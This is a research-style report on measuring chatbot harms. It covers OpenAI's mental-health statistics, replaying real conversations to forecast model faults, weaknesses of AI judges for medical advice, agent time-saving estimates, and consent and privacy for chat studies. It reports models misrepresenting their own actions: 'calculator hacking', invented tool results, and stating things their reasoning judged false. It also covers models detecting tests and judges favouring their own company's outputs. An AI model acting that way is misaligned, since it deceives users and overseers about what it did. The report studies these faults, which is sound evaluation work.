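| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Fewer unsatisfactory answers after the update |
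|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. By that count, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. In the suicide columns, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

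Because these categories are rare, false alarms could explain a large part of the percentages. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, that alone would produce the whole 0.01% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but gives no error rates for its classifiers, so readers can't correct the estimates.

A rough calculation suggests that the flagged messages aren't all random errors. In July 2025 users sent about 25 messages a week on average. If the flagged 0.01% of messages had been picked at random, nearly 0.25% of users would have been flagged in a given week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so the same people were probably sending several flagged messages each, as someone in a real crisis might. But a novelist writing about a character with delusions could produce the same pattern.

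The user figures measure distress, which people can feel without ChatGPT having done anything wrong. The last column covers ChatGPT's own behaviour, but shows only relative changes. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 60% of answers to 21%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people in crisis received a bad answer.

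OpenAI also wrote detailed descriptions of good and bad answers and used them both to train the model and to judge it. Clinicians provided a more independent check by comparing more than 1,800 answers. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If each had labelled a random half of the answers undesirable, they would still have agreed 50% of the time.

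OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which supplements OpenAI's description of the model's safety tests, explains that OpenAI built the new tests around cases in which its models were still giving poor answers, so the scores don't represent ordinary use.

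A company can introduce a new test and still release a model that does badly on it. GPT-5.1 was in use by 12 November, about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.2 system card that GPT-5.1 had scored lower on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. It cites GPT-5.1's own system card for this, so it probably knew about the lower scores when it released that model.

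### Replaying real conversations before release

Difficult test prompts can show that a model sometimes fails, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI has tried to solve this by replaying real conversations using an unreleased model. Its researchers first described the approach in December 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gave a fuller account in June 2026.

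The method has five steps:

1. Software samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of fault that nobody has listed.
4. A model judge counts known faults, such as inventing the results of a web search. Their share is the forecast for the new model.
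5. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The experiments used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

Replaying real messages also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test could behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled 99% to 100% of traditional tests as tests. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations (5.4%).

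The best-known finding from this method is "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Users would have had little reason to complain if the answer was right, and many wouldn't have known what the browser was doing. OpenAI hasn't published user ratings for these answers, so we can only infer that ratings missed the fault.

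Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release, but they ran this test after the release, when they already knew about the fault. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only important new fault they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so the evidence that the audit can find unexpected faults is limited to one success. OpenAI then added the behaviour to its list of things to check, and its system card for GPT-5.4 includes it among the deceptive behaviours that the company tests with representative prompts.

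In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use, so an outside researcher might have found the fault without access to ChatGPT's private data. However, the judge in the main tests could read the model's internal reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment faults rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled.

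### Faults the forecasts missed

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a fairly strict test of the method. Williams and colleagues finalized them after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates for the forecast period. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
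| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true something its reasoning indicated was false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that misstated tool results would become about three times as common. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted whether prohibited content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases with a large change, compared with 7 of 13 for predictions based on OpenAI's difficult test prompts. Overall, though, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

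The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the fault that had made the method look most useful. The method predicted that this fault would nearly disappear, but it became about three times as common. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and live ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the likely main cause.

The wrong forecast about emotional reliance may matter more to users. The replays predicted a slight fall, but answers that encouraged reliance became two and a half times as common. The method can't reproduce how a relationship between a user and a chatbot develops, because the new model writes only one answer in a conversation that an older model began. But simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts in early experiments, so this may not be the cause. OpenAI could measure the rise only by sampling real conversations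 after the release.

Rare faults are also hard to find in advance. The audit of GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 conversations, and the researchers calculated that it would probably catch any new fault that appeared in at least 0.003% of answers. This assumes that the audit detects every fault that occurs ten times or more. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, and at that volume a fault just below the 0.003% limit could occur about 70,000 times a day. A replay of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10 million.

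Public conversations are an especially poor basis for predicting faults in agents. When Sheahan and Carroll made predictions from WildChat, their errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with tools and longer tasks as for the other faults. WildChat's short chats from 2023 and 2024 contain few tasks of this kind.

OpenAI has tried testing an unreleased model by replaying its own employees' work with the coding agent Codex, with another model imitating the tools so that the unreleased model couldn't damage live systems. When the imitating model had the original records and a copy of the code, a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time. Such replays may help OpenAI predict faults in its own use of agents, but outside customers work with different tools and code.

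Some faults reach users before the company understands them, as flattery did with GPT-4o. A later case was a habit of mentioning goblins, which many users reportedly found funny. According to Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem*, a second-hand account, OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. If those figures are right, goblins came up almost 80 times as often per answer with "Nerdy" as without it. Users could notice the habit, but finding its source required counting goblin mentions across the different settings.

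## What a transcript cannot show about correctness, harm and outcomes

OpenAI could trace the goblins because they appeared in ChatGPT's answers, where software could count them. A transcript, the stored text of a conversation, contains much less evidence of how an answer affected the person who read it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on how well chatbots advise people about what care they need, cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. That is about 13% of all US adults, and most of them presumably made the decision after closing the chat.

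### Four questions about one answer

A researcher might ask a model judge any of these questions about a piece of advice:

1. Was it correct?
2. Was it appropriate, given what the user had said?
3. Did the user act on it?
4. Did it do the user any good or harm?

Suppose a man writes that his back hurts after moving furniture and asks what he can take. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen at the usual dose, with food, for a few days, and tells him to see a doctor if the pain gets worse. He thanks the chatbot and leaves. He also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, but never mentions it because he doesn't realize it matters. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

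A model judge would probably mark the advice correct, and for most people with a sore back it is. It is dangerous for him, but the judge can't learn that from the text. A judge with the right knowledge can determine correctness from the text only when the answer doesn't depend on unstated facts about the user, as with a sum or the date of a battle.

The transcript contains nearly everything a judge needs to decide whether the advice was appropriate. The chatbot neither asked about other medicines nor warned people on blood thinners, which was careless whether or not this man took them. A company can therefore count how often its chatbot asks such questions, even though it can't know which answers were wrong for which users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing medical chatbots partly on whether they ask the key questions first and correct a patient's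 unsafe plans.

The man's thanks don't show whether he took the tablets. If he did, the transcript would be the same whether he had no trouble or ended up in hospital. Even if a few people returned to report a bleed, as some users in the disempowerment study returned to express regret, a minimum group size would probably exclude their conversations from any published result.

Patients often leave out facts that matter. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the evidence for letting language models decide how urgently patients need care comes mostly from exams and complete written cases, whereas in practice the decisive fact may be one the patient hasn't mentioned. Doctors learn such facts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral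 letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

A careful answer can also leave the user unsure what to do. In *CARE-Bench*, one reply to a vague question about dizziness combines advice on self-care, a list of reasons to seek urgent care and a request for more information. A judge could approve each part, yet two people with the same symptoms could read the reply and make opposite plans.

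### Model judges compared with experts

Model judges do well when they only have to find something in the text. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract diagnoses from AI answers and decide whether the AI had echoed a clinician's suggestion. An experienced clinician checked the results. At least 95% of what each judge reported was correct (precision), and each judge found at least 96% of what it should have (recall, or sensitivity).

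Judging the quality of advice is harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, but agreement varied substantially with the task, the scoring instructions and the model. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time on whether clinical answers were correct, and another in which agreement was much lower in dietetics and mental health.

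Missing information is especially hard for a judge to detect. Users also have no sign that a warning is absent, so they have no reason to click thumbs-down. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of whether answers to patients left out something important for safety. One dataset had 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, which clinicians had checked for omissions.

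The researchers measured the judges by AUC, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on the 540 answers. The best score on a larger set from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, was 0.66. Clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

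Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't advise avoiding weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't warn about preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A company that publishes only the share of incomplete answers would hide this disagreement.

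The judges also flagged many gaps that the clinicians thought unimportant, much as Claude will find some fault when a question requires one. A stronger judge might do better, but the three tested included GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI uses for four of its five ChatGPT classifiers and which had the best score on HealthBench. That score is less certain than the others because GPT-4.1 decided which HealthBench answers were complete, using criteria that clinicians wrote.

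### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

AI companies usually have their own models judge their chatbots. If Claude had wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, it could tell a user so and then, as the judge, approve the answer. Running the judge again would probably produce the same mistake.

To test AI judges on incomplete conversations, the physician Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models from different companies reply to each. A suitable reply would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

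Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One found 52% suitable and the other 70%. The four judges found between 66% and 84% of these replies suitable, so all were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but not all were more lenient than the other. For the 28 replies where Afrasyab decided that important clinical information was missing, the judges' average suitability rate was 29 percentage points above the majority verdict of the clinicians and Afrasyab, compared with 21 points for all 50. This suggests that judges are too lenient in cases like that of the man on warfarin.

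The test was small, with 50 replies to 33 different messages. Software had cut 24 of those messages in the middle of a word, so some models may have been reacting to an obviously broken message.

The judges also tended to favour replies from their own company's model, even after Afrasyab adjusted for how lenient each judge was. The difference was about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5. Leaving out each model's own judge changed which model looked most cautious. Of the 24 possible ways to pair the four judges with the four models, the true pairing showed the strongest favouritism. With only four models, the test could not have given a clearer result, but a result this strong would still occur by chance about 4% of the time.

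*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) supports the finding. Specialists and several models judged the same pairs of AI answers to real questions from clinicians. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the rest of the ranking. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average rank correlation of −0.2 with the specialists', which is a slight tendency towards the reverse order.

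A judge model from another company would avoid favouritism, but the chatbot company would then have to send its users' conversations to a competitor or run an open model itself. A panel of judges may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study that compared five model judges with clinicians and found that combining the judges' verdicts improved agreement only a little. Models trained on much the same public text probably share some errors.

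### Studies with evidence from outside the chat

Researchers at Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, using medical scenarios for which the researchers already knew the correct condition. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that the language models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

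The models evidently had most of the necessary knowledge, so much of the loss must have occurred in the interaction between the chatbot and the person. People may have left out symptoms, or the chatbot may have named the right condition among several others and they chose a different one. Someone who knew the scenario could tell these failures apart by reading the conversations. An AI company sampling the same conversations wouldn't know what was wrong with the person, so the questions and answers would look plausible.

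The trial measured whether people reached the right conclusion, not whether anyone's health improved. Clinics can study health more easily because they see the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI tool that gives feedback to clinicians at Penda Health, a network of medical centres in Nairobi. Penda has kept electronic records of all patient visits since 2017 and uses them to monitor the quality of care, so it can compare the AI's advice with what the clinician did and whether the patient came back. Its results may not apply to people who consult a chatbot alone, because Penda's clinicians can examine the patient and overrule the AI.

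To study emotional effects, researchers at OpenAI and MIT combined ChatGPT conversations with questionnaires and a 28-day randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that most sampled users were fairly neutral or focused on tasks. Heavy users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less, both in ordinary use and in the trial.

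The trial assigned people different models and instructions for using them, but didn't set how much time they spent. Longer use was associated with worse well-being, but either could have caused the other. People who said they were lonely at the start also tended to do worse, which makes it more plausible that some unhappy people chatted longer. Voice models were associated with better well-being once the researchers adjusted for time spent. But a voice may change how long people talk, so adjusting for time loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

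A model judge reading the chats could have picked up signs of affection or dependence, but it would have had to guess how lonely each person was before the study and how they felt four weeks later, both of which the questionnaires measured.

### Estimating the time an agent saves

A transcript also doesn't show how long a task would have taken without AI. METR has asked models to estimate this and then tested their estimates.

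METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read shortened versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each. METR divided these estimates by the time the staff had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

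To check the judge, METR collected 34 human time estimates, 26 of them from staff looking at their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually longer. But the human estimates were also guesses made after the fact.

Two features of the method probably inflate the savings:

- The judge's instructions counted a task as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaining. METR found that the judge also tended to assume success when a user simply quit. This treats silence as approval, which is a familiar weakness of user ratings.
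- The judge read each transcript separately, so it couldn't tell when someone undid the work in a later session or started again from scratch.

People also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of work and found that this applied to 3.5 of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR therefore treats its figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain.

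METR's part of the 2026 pilot with Anthropic allowed a better test. Claude guessed how long the tasks in METR's Claude Code sample would have taken without AI, and METR compared similar guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that these guesses correlated with the real times but doesn't say how strongly.

A correlation doesn't show whether the guesses are the right size. If Claude's guesses were always three times too long, they would correlate perfectly with the real times, but a task that fell from 60 minutes to 30 would appear to have fallen from 180 to 30, a sixfold reduction instead of a twofold one.

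Comparisons between models could still be accurate. If a newer model cut the same task to 20 minutes, the apparent saving would rise from sixfold to ninefold and the true one from twofold to threefold, both increases of 50%. METR's preliminary finding that newer models save more time is therefore more reliable than any single estimate of the saving, provided that Claude's errors are about the same for the tasks people give to each model.

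A successful check of one method may not apply to another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates engineers' effort from the changes they submit to software projects. It says METR's factor of two to three doesn't transfer directly to its own figures, because Epoch's judge reads the code changes and not the full transcripts.

### What agents do elsewhere

An agent's transcript can be better evidence of correctness than an ordinary chat, because it may include the code the agent wrote and test results. But the agent's most important actions may affect people and systems that the AI company can't observe. According to Anthropic's privacy policy, as recorded by the website ConductAtlas, Claude's outputs may send communications, modify files or interact with other companies' services, depending on the permissions users grant.

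Suppose a shop owner's AI agent emails 40 customers and offers each the wrong refund amount. The transcript shows that the emails were sent, and a model judge might count the task as complete. The complaints go to the shop's inbox, and the owner corrects the mistake by phone. Even if the AI company sampled every conversation the owner had with the agent, it might not learn about the error.

The transcript can also be wrong about what happened in the session, since agents sometimes misstate the results of their tools, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.4. When one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions can look like messages from a person. METR acknowledged this risk, though it found no such confusion in a spot check of 100 messages from its most advanced user.

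Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject, but a successful session can still produce code that fails a month later. The research also estimated, from freelance job postings, that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over seven months. The price of a freelance job is only a rough guide to what the result was worth to the person who wanted it.

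### Asking people what happened

A company could follow up the conversation about back pain with a short survey a week later, asking the man whether he took the tablets and how he was. To match his reply to the advice, the company would have to keep a link between his account and a medical conversation, and the reply would be new health information. An anonymous survey would avoid this but couldn't show which advice led to which result. The people who were harmed most might also be the least likely to reply.

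People can misjudge even their own benefits. In a METR (2026) survey about AI and work, respondents estimated the increase in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research in which perceived gains differed from measured gains. METR suspects that the highest estimates are too high, based on an early look at public work.

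Interviews allow more detailed questions. Anthropic has a research tool called Anthropic Interviewer and says that, for sessions since 23 March 2026, it may combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. It also collects account data and may analyse several interviews with the same person together to see how their views change. Employees who need the answers for their work can read them, and Anthropic may share them with outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices the participant makes during the session. The interview is attached to an account even if the usage summaries are anonymous.

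Most studies of outcomes have to follow people over time, which also weakens a protection that ordinary conversation analysis has. In its list of privacy threats, Anthropic reasons that attackers gain little by combining its published studies because each uses a new random sample, but says it would reconsider this assessment if it supported research that follows people over time.

Data donation lets outside researchers ask about outcomes without the company's help. For example, the volunteers who exported their ChatGPT histories for the study of health advice could also have reported whether they saw a doctor. But researchers then hold the conversations themselves, which may describe relatives and friends who never agreed to take part.

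Randomized trials give the clearest evidence of whether a chatbot caused an outcome, because chance decides who uses it. Trials of AI at work are becoming harder to run because people are less willing to work without it. METR (2026) has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with software developers, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer drop out or break the rules. Trials collect a lot of information about each participant, but only with that person's consent.

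A company could use a small trial or panel to check its analysis of everyone else's conversations. With the participants' consent, it would run its usual model judge on their chats and compare the verdicts with what later happened to the participants, such as how often advice the judge approved ended badly. It could then estimate the judge's errors without asking millions of other users what they did next, although volunteers might differ from those users in ways that affect the estimate.

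## What users are told, expect and do in response

Members of a consenting panel would know that researchers were studying their chats. Companies mostly ask their other users for permission to train models on their chats, and the answer doesn't necessarily determine whether those chats can appear in an aggregate study.

### One switch, several uses

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only with permission, except for chats that its safety systems had flagged or users had reported. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) changed this. Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they didn't. The change didn't apply to business plans or the API.

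Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes Claude.ai's policy change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. According to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, users who didn't want their chats used for training had to turn off "You can help improve Claude" before tapping "Accept", so anyone who just tapped "Accept" agreed to training.

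The switch covers some uses of a Claude chat but not others:

| What Anthropic may do with a chat | Can the user refuse? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Train models on it | Yes, with the switch or by using an incognito chat | Chats that safety systems flag, and chats the user rates or reports |
| Keep it for five years | Yes, with the switch | Chats the user rates |
| Let a few training staff see it, without the user's ID | Yes, with the switch | Safety staff may still review flagged chats |
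| Include it in aggregate studies | Anthropic describes no way to do so | |

In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic promises users who turn off the model improvement setting that it won't use their new chats for future training, although earlier chats stay in models it has already trained. Anthropic's help page on Clio mentions no opt-out.

In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, METR's Claude Code sample was limited to people who had left the switch on. Anthropic states no such limit for the Claude.ai conversations in the Stanford and Oxford studies, so those samples may include people who turned the switch off in October 2025.

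Anthropic already treated training and data analysis separately when training was opt-in. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled out most training without consent but allowed the company to analyse and aggregate usage data.

The latest large revision, in July 2026, made the separation clearer. ConductAtlas compared it with the January version, which let Anthropic use chats to "train our models and improve our Services" unless the user opted out. A user could have read that as a right to refuse studies meant to improve the product. In the July version, the opt-out applies to training and improving "Anthropic AI models". Anthropic also added research on the societal impacts of AI to its list of purposes and stated that it may publish aggregated findings.

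Few users will compare two versions of a privacy policy, so the company's own summary matters more. In Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the entry for July covers connected apps, age checks and people who join research interviews. It omits the new research purpose and the narrower wording of the opt-out. Anthropic correctly tells users there that they can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models, but they could easily get the impression that the opt-out covers everything. Anthropic published another version of the policy in September 2026, with changes mainly for residents of South Korea.

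User feedback is more voluntary than aggregate analysis of conversations but often less private, because rating an answer can give the company more information. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and use it for research and training. Anthropic first removes the user's ID, and it doesn't combine the conversation with the user's others. But even someone who has turned off training shares the entire conversation by clicking thumbs-down on a bad answer about a rash.

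### Other companies

OpenAI's large 2025 aggregate study of ChatGPT use excluded people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. That doesn't commit the company to exclude them from every analysis.

Microsoft researchers Hicke and Tomlinson used Bing Copilot conversations under the company's general privacy statement, after an internal review of ethics, privacy and compliance. They describe no separate consent for the study. Filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data, and every published figure covers more than 200 users.

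*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares large developers' privacy policies, mostly on training with user data. It found that OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so. But BGR told its readers they could stop Google from training Gemini on their data, so Google may have a setting that its policy doesn't make obvious. Amazon, Google and OpenAI reserved the right to train on uploaded files, while Microsoft excluded them from training. Policies, including Anthropic's, have changed quickly, so some of these details may be out of date.

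### What users find acceptable

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Respondents had clear reservations about chatbot privacy and considered their chats about as sensitive as their browsing history. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35% had asked about personal finances and 27% had used it for mental health support.

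The respondents also judged hypothetical cases in which someone obtained ChatGPT conversations. The cases varied in details such as the kind of conversation and whether the users had consented. The conditions of the transfer affected the respondents' judgments most. Consent and the removal of personal details affected both how appropriate they found the transfer and how much it worried them. Anonymity significantly affected only how appropriate they found it.

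The respondents cared about being asked for permission as well as about anonymity, which is awkward for companies that rely on anonymity alone. The evidence is limited, since people may be stricter about an imaginary case than about a setting in an app they use every day.

Small observational studies show that users' settings can be a weak indication of their preferences. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), participants used a chatbot with a panel of privacy controls. Four opted out of training, and some of them saw this as an easy way to protect their information from later use. Another said "I would opt out of this" but left training on after reading the description, which resembled ChatGPT's. A sixth allowed training because they had already removed the most important details from their messages.

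Some participants asked the chatbot itself to protect their data. That might change the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't change what the company stores.

Researchers who collect donated chat histories have to explain much more. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), volunteers learned before uploading anything that the researchers wanted their complete history, would never publish the raw conversations and would let them withdraw. A company can't easily explain this much to hundreds of millions of people, but it could put two sentences about aggregate studies next to the setting that controls whether chats are used for training.

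### Do people hold back?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid a legitimate question because someone may be watching. Some caution is sensible, and Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* advises users to think before they share bank details, health records or passwords. Leaving out a card number rarely makes an answer worse, but leaving out a medicine can, as with the man on warfarin who asked what to take for his back.

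The survey suggests that worry doesn't stop people from raising private subjects, but it can't show how much more they would have asked if they had felt safe. It included only ChatGPT users, so it missed anyone who avoided ChatGPT because of privacy concerns. Respondents may also have reported their use inaccurately. They reported much less sexual role play, creative writing and programming than researchers have found in chat logs, although some of that gap could come from who took part.

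The privacy-panel study recorded what people did, which is stronger evidence than what they say they would do. Some removed details or opted out. But the panel drew their attention to privacy, and people may be less careful when they are alone with an ordinary chatbot.

The best-known evidence from everyday behaviour comes from search engines and Wikipedia after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed how much internet data the US government was collecting. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), analysed Google search volume in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. Searches fell for terms that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), studied views of 48 Wikipedia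 articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped suddenly and continued to decline.

Both studies compare periods before and after one event, so other news could explain part of the change. The people in them also had reason to fear a government, which is more frightening than a company counting requests on topics such as recipes. The fall in personally sensitive searches is more relevant to chatbots, because people often explain their situation to a chatbot to get a better answer, and so reveal more than they would in a search.

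A chatbot company could run a similar test on its own users. Anthropic began showing existing users its 2025 pop-up on a known date, so it could have compared how often they discussed health or sex before and after seeing it. It would have had to do this at the time, because it keeps chats for only 30 days if the user refused. It would also have needed to check whether any drop was seasonal, since the pop-up appeared just as many students were going back to school.

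### Does aggregation make consent unnecessary?

The argument for studying conversations without users' permission starts from the idea that a privacy violation harms people because somebody learns something about them. If a study reveals only that many users are looking for jobs, nobody learns that any particular person is. On this view, the study does nothing to individual users that would require their permission, and the public gains knowledge it couldn't get otherwise. Anthropic uses the job-hunting example in its threat model and says such a fact is not a privacy harm, "however sensitive the topic".

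The argument depends on the protections working, which the companies using heuristic methods can't guarantee. But suppose they do. There are still three replies.

Someone might object to a model reading their diary even if the model never told anyone. Claude has already read the conversation in order to reply to it, so a second reading to count languages or topics seems to add little intrusion. The objection is stronger when the model infers something the person never said, such as whether they were lonely or frustrated, as in the Oxford group's study. The person wrote to get an answer, and the second reading produces a judgement about them for somebody else's purposes.

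Published findings can harm whole groups, including people who have never used a chatbot. Suppose a company reported that people who write in a certain language ask unusually often about avoiding immigration checks. An official who read this might treat every speaker of the language with more suspicion. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because the finding would be nearly the same without any one person's chats. Individual consent wouldn't either, since the finding would still affect those who refused. Anthropic leaves group privacy to the design and approval of each study, so protection depends heavily on the people who approve the questions, who in the pilot were Anthropic's own staff.

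Leaving the training setting on is weak evidence that a user agrees to it, particularly when it is on by default and a few lines of text can change a person's mind. It is even weaker evidence of agreement to aggregate analysis, because the pop-up asked only about training. In its 2024 announcement of Clio, Anthropic responded to the worry that users might find the system invasive by promising to be open about what it does and finds. That openness lets users object only if they come across a help page or a research post, and their only way to act on an objection is to stop using Claude.

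The case for asking users' permission is weak for broad counts of everyday uses and much stronger for inferences about a person's feelings, health or relationships. Anthropic already considers sensitivity in its threat model, where narrowing a cluster to twenty people is worse if the subject is ending a relationship than if it is swimming. It could apply the same reasoning to consent and let users refuse the more intimate studies.

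### How withdrawal changes the results

Letting people refuse is likely to bias the results, because those who refuse are unlikely to be typical. For example, 5% of a million conversations might be about mental health. If users withdrew 40% of those and 10% of all others, 30,000 of the remaining 885,000 would be about mental health, or 3.4%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, since the same people would be missing from it.

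Withdrawal can also create false trends. If a news story about chatbot privacy caused the withdrawals, the company would see mental health conversations fall from 5% to 3.4% and might conclude that fewer people needed that kind of help. The published shares would be least reliable for the subjects people most want to keep private.

The size of the possible error depends on how many conversations are missing. If $m$ is the missing share of all conversations and $p$ is a category's share of those that remain, the true share $\theta$ must lie between two limits:

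$$p(1-m) \le \theta \le p(1-m)+m$$

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing conversations belong to the category, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. With a measured share of 5%, the limits are:

| Missing conversations | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 24% |

An opt-out does little damage to a study unless many people refuse. In that case the damage is serious, but the refusals are also strong evidence that users object. A company can count the excluded conversations without reading them, so it could publish that number beside the percentages it reports.

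The formula doesn't cover people who leave the switch on but censor themselves. Their chats remain in the sample, and a classifier may label them correctly, but people who ask about "a friend's" drinking or never mention drinking make the problem look rarer than it is. An opt-out that people trust might reduce this error, because those who use it can write freely, and researchers can at least see from the share who opt out how much the study has lost.

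## Data protection law and court orders to keep or hand over chats

In the European Union, a company that studies chats without asking its users must still meet the conditions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, whether people or software handle it, so having a model read the chats instead of an employee doesn't exempt the company.

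### From the raw chat to the published result

| Step | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|
| The company stores the chats | Yes |
| A model reads and summarises them | Yes, even if no person sees them |
| Software embeds and groups the summaries | Yes, as long as the company can connect a summary to an account |
| Safety staff look at clusters that they can trace to accounts | Yes |
| The company publishes cluster names and percentages | Only if someone could still identify a person |

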